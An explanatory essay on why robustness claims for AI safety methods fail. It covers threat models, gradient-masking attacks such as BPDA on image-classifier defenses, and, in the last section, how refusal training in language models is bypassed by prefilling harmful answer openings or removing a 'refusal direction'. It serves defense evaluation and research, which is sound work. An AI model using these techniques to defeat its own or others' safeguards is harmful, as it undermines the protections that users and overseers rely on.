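# Why strong robustness claims for safety methods keep failing, and how to state them

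## What a robustness claim says and what can refute it

Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to resist instructions that outsiders plant in the text it reads. In July 2025 its developers reported that such attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Three months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a 96% success rate in the same test setting. Both figures can be accurate, because the developers used a static benchmark, which is a fixed list of attacks, while Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which they tuned against this particular defense.

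A robustness claim is a statement that a method keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. AI developers make such claims when they publish a new safety method, and often again when they release a model that depends on it. The modern literature grew out of work on image classifiers. In 2013 researchers described adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many defenses were proposed, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few had survived attacks designed against them. Nasr and colleagues list similar failures among defenses against tampering with training data, methods for making a model forget, and methods for hiding whose data went into a model.

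Robustness claims are made for several kinds of methods. Defenses for image classifiers aim to keep the label correct when an attacker changes the pixels. Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests; an input that gets past it is a jailbreak. Filters screen a model's inputs or outputs. They overlap with defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. Erasure, or unlearning, removes a concept or a body of knowledge from a trained model. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that lets a detector recognize AI-generated text or images. Protective noise is a faint pattern that the owner of a picture adds to stop AI systems from exploiting it. Because the owner cannot adjust this protection once the picture is out, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such methods,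 gives little weight to tests against attackers who do not know about the protection. Certificates are mathematical proofs that no attack within stated limits succeeds on a given input.

### The threat model

These claims have little content without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues build it from goals, knowledge and capabilities. Capabilities include both what the attacker can access and how many resources the attacker can use, so it is clearer to count four parts: goals, knowledge, access and budget.

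The attacker's aim determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label, which is harder to get. A malware author wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

The field's rule about what an attacker should be assumed to know comes from nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy steals everything but the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, sets it beside Claude Shannon's later version: "the enemy knows the system." Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and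 nobody can work it out by querying the model. For example, a defender may use secret random numbers drawn afresh for each input, as long as the attacker knows how they are drawn. Adding the same secret random vector to every output is not allowed, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

An attacker's access ranges from white-box, where the attacker sees the model's weights and the defense, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services fall in between because they also reveal the probabilities behind an output, which helps the attacker. Access also includes limits on what the attacker may alter. Work on image classifiers commonly lets the attacker change every pixel but caps the size of the change at a small number, ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it as precise enough to study. They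 also expect a classifier that fails under it to fail under more realistic conditions.

The attacker's budget consists of attempts, computing time, money and hours of skilled work. Nasr and colleagues set it high because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how long it holds out. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break in 24 hours does not deserve the prestige of cryptography, where a break can require more computation than current technology can deliver.

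Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim without a threat model is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. No defense can withstand an attacker with no limits, who can flip bits in the model's weights or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. But a defender who has stated no limits can dismiss every successful attack as out of scope. Once limits are stated, an attack must stay within them to refute the claim. Suppose a paper claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in straight-line distance, where each image is treated as a list of numbers. An attack that exceeds this distance but changes no pixel by more than 0.1 may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim.

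### Why tests bound robustness from above

Once the threat model is fixed, the claim takes a definite form. Let T be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, where an attack is a whole procedure that someone can run on many targets. Let S(a) be the attack success rate of attack a, the share of targets on which it succeeds under a stated number of attempts and a stated way of scoring. The claim is then

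$$\text{for every attack } a \text{ in } T:\quad S(a) \le p.$$

The claim is false if any attack in T has a success rate above p, so producing one such attack refutes it. A failed attack only shows that one more member of T has a success rate of at most p, and T is nearly always too large to test in full.

For image classifiers Carlini and colleagues write the same idea as a worst-case average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

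For an image x with correct label y, the attacker chooses the image x′ within distance ε of x that gives the classifier f the highest loss L. This loss is then averaged over images. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is the highest error rate that any permitted attacker can cause, and robust accuracy in the strict sense is one minus that rate.

A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate an average, but the worst case for a modern network is usually impossible to compute exactly. An attack algorithm searches for it and returns the worst image it found, which may fall well short of the true worst case. Measured error is therefore at most the true worst-case error, and measured robust accuracy is at least the true figure, so testing gives only an upper bound on robustness. A weak attack makes this bound loose but still valid, and a reader who mistakes a loose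 bound for an estimate will think the defense is better than it is.

A lower bound on robustness has to come from proof. A certificate for an input proves that no permitted change alters the label. *Position* (2025) explains that this guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, given the assumptions in the threat model. Suppose certificates cover 40 of 100 test images and the best known attack leaves 60 correctly labeled. The true number of images on which the model is robust is between 40 and 60. Better attacks can narrow this range from above, and better proofs from below. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses the two numbers to check each other. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every attack strength in the experiment, as it must be if the certificates are sound. A missing certificate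 doesn't prove that a model is weak, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a loose proof method can fail on a robust model.

Random testing is especially bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate attacker may find it at once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) accordingly treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and holds that no finite set of tests can give full assurance for a general-purpose system. Tests that find no failures still provide some evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 520 harmless answers are substantial evidence against a failure that would occur once in a hundred prompts,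 but almost no evidence against one that would occur once in a hundred thousand.

### Absolute, rate and cost claims

The word "robust" covers at least three claims, and different evidence refutes each.

Under an absolute claim, no attack in T works, so p is zero. One success within the threat model refutes it. A certificate is an absolute claim about a single input. Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one altered input inside the certified range that changes the prediction is enough to falsify the guarantee.

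A rate claim puts an upper limit, p, on how often attacks succeed. A single success doesn't refute it, because the claim allows for some. To refute it, an attack within T must succeed on a larger share of targets than p, over enough targets that chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate is 2%, three or more successes in 100 independent trials will happen about one time in three, and ten or more will happen less than once in ten thousand.

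The later result refutes Meta SecAlign's 2% only if that figure is meant to hold "for every attack". As a ceiling on the success rate of any attack that an informed adversary might design, 2% was too low by a factor of 48. It is still correct as the measured success rate of one fixed list of attacks.

Claims about rates also need to state which population of targets they cover, because an average can hide weak spots. Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabeled a few training images, trained image classifiers on the data, and then searched for small changes to those images that would make the classifier give the correct label. Against one standard defense, the search succeeded on 91% of the mislabeled images whose wrong labels the classifier had learned, while an ordinary attack fooled the same classifier on 37% of the images it had classified correctly. The two rates aren't fully comparable,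 because pushing an image back toward its true label is plausibly easier than pushing it away. Still, a reader can't tell from "90% robust accuracy" which tenth of the inputs fails, or how easily.

A cost claim holds that breaking the method takes at least C in money, computing time or skilled labor. One break that takes less than C refutes it, provided the attacker accurately recorded the resources used. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a computer-assurance meeting, describes an experiment from Chalmers University of Technology in which students tried to break into a system. The times to a breach appeared to be exponentially distributed, with a mean of four hours. That mean can't serve as C, because a cost claim needs a minimum, and under such a distribution more than a fifth of breaches take less than an hour.

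Market prices can also measure security. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes a bug bounty, a standing reward for reporting flaws, as an economic guarantee that the system is at least as secure as the sum its owner would pay for a break. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security if capable people never looked for flaws or could sell them elsewhere for more. Böhme cites a broker offering $20 million for a complete attack on a phone. Prices also change, so a claim about the cost of a break should include a date.

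### Which errors evidence can correct

Each claim so far has been that a method is enough to stop certain attacks. People giving safety advice often claim instead that a measure is necessary. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can refute a claim that a measure is enough, but never a claim that it is necessary.

Security concerns the future, since a system is secure only if it will avoid bad outcomes. A bad outcome shows that a system was not secure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a bad outcome may still occur. To say that a measure X is sufficient is to say that every system with X is secure, and one break in a system with X refutes this. To say that X is necessary is to say that every secure system has X. Refuting that would take a secure system without X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley used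 a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because the account might still be broken into tomorrow.

Security measures therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Herley cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts who followed the rule of using a separate password for each would have to memorize 4,525 random bits if the passwords were moderately strong, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of π.

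Weakening a claim from "necessary" to "improves security" does not by itself make it refutable. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes refute the claim only if it specifies when a difference should appear. Herley's remedy is to state those conditions in advance. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not work, because no one can establish that it was met. A time limit also helps. The prediction that someone will guess a password becomes falsifiable if it says they will do so within a year.

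Herley draws a second distinction, between assumptions about what attackers cannot do and assumptions about what they can. If a defender wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack exposes the mistake, but nothing ever exposes a wrong assumption that they can. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, illustrate both with an attacker who can obtain a file of scrambled passwords but cannot make more than 10¹⁴ guesses. An attacker who makes more guesses disproves the limit, but if no attacker ever gets the file, the defender never learns that preparing for its theft was needless.

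A threat model contains assumptions about what attackers can do and about what they cannot or will not do. The second kind set the model's limits. An attack from outside those limits refutes the assumption that they describe real attackers, but it does not refute the claim about T. Kerckhoffs's principle is an assumption about what attackers can do. It may well be too pessimistic in some cases, and a defender who follows it will not find out. The usual defense of the principle is that attackers exploit the opposite error, which is to underestimate what they can do.

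Even a claim backed by a proof can be refuted by observation. Herley and van Oorschot stress that a proof covers a mathematical system, and only observation can show whether the real system matches it. Böhme gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of code whose developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof that it keeps information confidential. Some years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets by measuring tiny differences in running time, which the proof did not cover.

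Böhme still sees value in such proofs; verified systems like seL4 are among the most secure in existence. Böhme proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, drawing on Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics. Researchers build a defense, look for evidence against it, and work out why it failed. They then repair both the system and the method behind it against the most general version of the attack they can identify, and start looking again.

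This loop can add protections but never removes them, so it has the same one-way correction that worried Herley. A claim about a repaired defense is also a new claim. Attacks that failed against the original may succeed against the repaired version, so researchers have to run the tests again, with attacks designed for the new version.

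## Image-classifier defenses tested with attacks that did not fit them

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter those scores. Developers train the classifier with a similar calculation, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. An attacker instead adjusts the image to increase the loss. Both use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight or pixel changes.

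The most common gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give its basic step. When the threat model limits the change to each pixel separately, the step is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x_i is the image after i steps, y is its correct label, α is the step size, and B is the set of images within ε of the original. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack starts at a random image in B and repeats the step, sometimes a thousand times or more.

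Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color images in ten classes, with ε set at 8/255. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in grayscale, the usual limit is 0.3 of the range. An ordinary classifier has no resistance to attacks within these limits. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, includes for comparison one undefended network, which labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255.

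### Three ways to hide the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fails when the gradient is useless, even if images that fool the classifier exist well within the allowed perturbation. This problem is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found three forms of it in newly published defenses.

Shattered gradients come from an operation whose gradient is missing or wrong. If a defense rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though the classifier behind the rounding step is as easy to fool as before.

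Some defenses produce stochastic gradients because they resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network each time they run. PGD computes a gradient for one random draw, but the classifier then uses another. Many altered images would still fool the classifier on most draws. An attacker can find them by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation.

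Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations. For example, a defense may clean an image by repeatedly running a network on its own output. The gradient of this loop is a product of many factors, so it can shrink almost to zero or grow too large to use. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

Many of the defenses that shatter gradients put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor has to leave the image recognizable, so g(x) is close to x. If g were exactly the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged, its derivative would be 1. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the image through g as usual, but treat g as the identity when they compute the gradient:

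$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values 0.56 and 0.33, and g rounds each to one decimal place, so f receives 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier f answers "cat" whenever its score, twice the first value minus three times the second, is positive. Here the score is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the answer is "cat". The true gradient of the whole system is zero, because no tiny change to 0.56 or 0.33 alters what f receives, so PGD stays where it started. If the attacker instead treats g as the identity when computing the gradient, the result is (2, −3), so the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Moving each by 8/255, about 0.031, gives 0.529 and 0.361. These round to 0.5 and 0.4, which lowers the score to −0.2, and the answer is no longer "cat".

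The general version of this trick is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker replaces the part of a defense that interferes with the gradient with any smooth function that resembles it, but only when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballots, found gradients of exactly zero in networks with no defense. It traces them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The networks were so confident that their probabilities were rounded to exactly 1 and 0. Using a different loss function solved the problem.

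### The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. A detector tries to recognize and reject altered images, which seemed easier than labeling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it was trained but did not have the trained detector, and one who knew everything about it. Six of the ten were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

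One of the detectors was a second neural network trained to separate natural images from altered ones. On MNIST it was 98% accurate against an attacker who did not know about it. Once Carlini and Wagner included the detector's output in the loss that their attack optimized, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images that turned out to be specific to MNIST, where the border pixels are nearly always black and typical attacks brighten them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

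Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness; the study left out two defenses with certificates and one with only a black-box security claim. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model in its own paper. The partly broken defense, Defense-GAN, redraws each image with an image generator before classifying it, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. One of the seven was a detection method whose developers said they had not intended it as a defense, so including it in the count is slightly harsh.

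The original tests were often close to the attack that later worked. One team defended a classifier by resizing and padding images at random, but tested it only against attacks on a small, fixed set of random patterns. The team dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, but later attackers reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws. Another team randomly switched off parts of its network and tested this defense with a single gradient step computed from a single draw.

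Developers responded to this criticism by using adaptive attacks more often. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team still circumvented all thirteen defenses it selected from recent leading conferences. The team chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail, but it does show that an adaptive test by a defense's own developers was weak evidence of robustness.

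Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques. Many developers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. For example, one detector adds noise to an image and rejects the image if its scores shift in an unusual way. Its developers adapted PGD to the noise by averaging over it, but the attack still pushed the classifier toward extreme confidence in the wrong label, which also triggers the detector. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to matching the raw scores of a natural image from another class, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

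Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the classifier's scores jump when the input changes slightly. Its developers tested it with 20 to 40 steps of PGD and with transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds images that fool a separately trained copy and tries them on the original. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. The team smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to the image, and their attack reduced accuracy almost to zero.

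The table compares the developers' tests with later tests for five of the defenses from 2018 and 2020. Adversarial training, which appears in two rows, means training a classifier on attacked images.

| Defense | Developers' attack | Their result | Later attack | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a row of zeros and ones) with adversarial training | Gradient attack adapted to the encoding | 80% accuracy | BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding | 30% accuracy |
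| Random resizing and padding | Attack on a few fixed random patterns | 32.8% accuracy | Gradient averaged over random patterns | 0% accuracy |
| PixelDefend (an image generator cleans the input) | No attack through the whole defense | 46% accuracy | BPDA | 9% accuracy |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Short PGD runs and transfer attacks | 50.0% accuracy | Gradient averaged over random shifts | 0.16% accuracy |
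| Noise-based detector | PGD averaged over noise | 71.4% detected | Imitation of a natural image's scores | 0% detected |

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defense, but they wrote this before AI agents could write attack code.

### Five warning signs

Masked gradients leave traces in the results of a test. Athalye and colleagues list five:

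- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could ignore the extra information and do at least as well.
- An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time, although such an attacker could replace the image with a different one.
- Random sampling finds fooling images where the gradient attack finds none.
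- A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate. Every image that the smaller limit allows is also within the larger one.

A competent attack should not produce any of these results, so they point to a fault in the test. One of them appeared in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% under a black-box attack that used images made for another model. *Keep It Real* (2025) found the same pattern when testing defenses that compress an image before classifying it. With one compressor, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD, 48.76% under black-box PGD, and 0.98% when the attack used a neural network to approximate the compressor's gradient. Compressors that produced more realistic images lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks, so masking does not explain every preprocessor's score.

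Flaws in a test can be hard to spot. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in the paper on the noise-based detector, partly because its developers reported little besides the detection rate. The attack software may also be at fault. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier, so a test could count a successful attack as a failure. They propose six automatic checks, including one for this error, and caution that passing them all does not rule out a stronger attack.

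In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted a paper whose results showed several of the warning signs. The defense, SABRE, cleans an image and passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense. They also reported accuracy above 60% on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range. Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that this is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray, and no classifier can do better than 10% on ten classes of identical images. On a set of spoken commands, SABRE's accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

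*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced these results to the evaluation code. SABRE's preprocessor had a usable gradient, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, which treated it as the identity when computing gradients. This approximation had exposed weaknesses in other defenses, but here it hid them by replacing a good gradient with a worse one. After Carlini changed one line to remove it, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and then to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

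The developers then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with another tiny change:

- The first revision rounded pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed away from the fooling images. Putting BPDA back made every attack on CIFAR-10 succeed. On MNIST only 21% succeeded, which Carlini attributes to the revised code turning each pixel fully black or white, a simple measure known since 2017 that does better without SABRE.
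- The next revision rounded values inside the preprocessor, which made the gradient zero. Carlini skipped the rounding while searching for fooling images and restored it for the final test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%.
- The last revision removed the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, which is worse than guessing.

The SABRE paper described the defense as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but its developers had not run any adaptive attack. They later told Carlini that they had meant SABRE to resist only the attacks considered in the paper. None of Carlini's attacks refutes that narrower claim, because it covers only a fixed set of attacks.

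### Why adversarial training held

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study did not mask gradients. Both used adversarial training, and the better known of them, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. During training it looks for network weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

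This is the worst-case average loss defined earlier, with the altered image written as x + δ, and training now minimizes it over the weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum. Adversarial training also adds nothing between the image and the network that could interfere with the gradient.

Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all five warning signs. They made a modest claim, because PGD still fooled the network on about half of the images. That success rate is at least evidence that the attack's gradients worked.

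How well adversarial training works depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had only 30% accuracy under attack, well below adversarial training alone, because its developers had trained it against a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several combined defenses.

Mądry and colleagues' classifier now has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, only about three points below the 2018 figure after eight years of better attacks. RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, held 98 defended models. In April 2026 the best model on that list, whose training included 300 million synthetic images, labeled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and had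 a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It therefore still mislabels more than a quarter of the test images under attack, even though people hardly notice the changes.

AutoAttack does not adapt to the defense being tested, so it can overstate robustness. RobustBench therefore lists the best known attack result next to AutoAttack's and ranks defenses by the lower figure. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse, a component added to an already trained classifier, appeared to raise the top-ranked model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack that used BPDA, the figure was 73.10%, slightly lower than the model's accuracy without MeanSparse. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker reused images made for the model it was based on. AutoAttack alone was enough to expose the worst entries, four published defenses with robust accuracies below 2%.

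The success of adversarial training is also narrow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and does not transfer between threat models. Accuracy measured against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who alters a few pixels drastically or rotates the image.

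### Purifiers, 2024 to 2026

Diffusion purifiers are the most prominent recent failures. They use a diffusion model, which is an image generator that learns to remove noise. The purifier adds random noise to an incoming image to try to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise step by step before classification. This process is random and involves a very long computation, two of the sources of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

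The 2022 paper on DiffPure, an influential purifier, used approximate gradients because the full calculation did not fit in computer memory. Later researchers found the approximation flawed. *ADBM* (2024) retested DiffPure at 8/255 with better gradients. As the purifier added more noise, robust accuracy rose from 42% to 49%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 88%. These figures are close to those of the adversarially trained classifier from 2018.

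*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identifies a second error in earlier tests, besides inaccurate gradients: they purified each attacked image only once. Purification is random, so an attacker whose image is classified correctly can resubmit it and may succeed on a later attempt. Tramèr and colleagues had found an extreme case in 2020, a randomized classifier that mislabeled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it was mislabeled. A claim about a randomized defense therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets.

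Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes across an image. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% robust accuracy against it. The attack keeps the altered image perceptually similar to the original but does not follow the usual per-pixel limit, so this result alone does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of at most 8/255.

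*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that does keep to such a limit. Wang and colleagues ran PGD against one public diffusion purifier, averaging over its randomness. They computed gradients through the purifier because treating it as the identity works poorly against diffusion purifiers. They then tried the resulting images on other purifiers without adjusting them. On average, 80.4% of the attacks succeeded against filters, compressors and diffusion purifiers, with changes of at most 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The attacker knew the classifier, which stayed the same throughout. The result therefore shows that keeping the purifier secret offers little protection, but not how well the attack would work if the classifier were secret too.

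Some developers of newer defenses expect this kind of failure and test for it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes an addition to adversarially trained classifiers and warns that the addition's abrupt internal switches would make standard gradient attacks fail. Wang therefore attacks the defense through several smoother substitute models. *TARO* presents its own purifier, which remains substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack. The developers of both defenses tested their own work, as had the developers of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

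## Refusal training tested on a narrow range of inputs

Threat models for image classifiers usually limit how far an attacker may change each pixel. Language models have no comparable limit, because the attacker writes the whole input. An attacker can phrase a harmful request in any wording, language or format, and can spread it over many messages. Refusal training should make a model decline in all of these cases, but developers can train and test the model on only a small sample of them.

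### What refusal training rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a very large collection of writing. It has no particular tendency to refuse. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, on example conversations in which the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal. For a request x and an example answer y, this training adjusts the weights θ to minimize

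$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Preference training usually follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of answers that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, would rate highly.

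Refusal training rewards refusals only for the requests that occur in training. Many rules fit those examples, and some of them don't cover the same requests in another form. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks to two features of this training. The model has to infer the developer's standards from labeled examples without seeing them in writing, and it has to answer at once, with no time to reason about borderline cases.

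The form of a request affects whether a model refuses it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked directly and 19.3% under an attack that used other languages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less reliably when a question is multiple-choice than when it is open-ended.

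### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training had mostly changed how replies begin. They gave 330 harmful instructions to small open models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

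Qi and colleagues took base models, which had no refusal training, and started their answers with the first few words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and base models have already learned this from ordinary writing. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

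To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model along a set of harmful answers. At each position k they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they diverge. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

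Neither kind of training does much to prevent this. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts with harmful advice and then refuses. In preference training, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never goes on to give a harmful answer, so training almost never penalizes it for doing so. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little, because the opening has already made them likely.

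Qi and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This often made models more robust to common attacks. However, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that an attacker can push a reply off course in the middle as well as at the start.

### The refusal direction

While it processes text, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these numbers. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and subtracted one average from the other:

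$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one layer and one position near the end of the input. Each layer and position gives a candidate r, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

They repeated this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Without interference, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed the component along r from the activations, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added r, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

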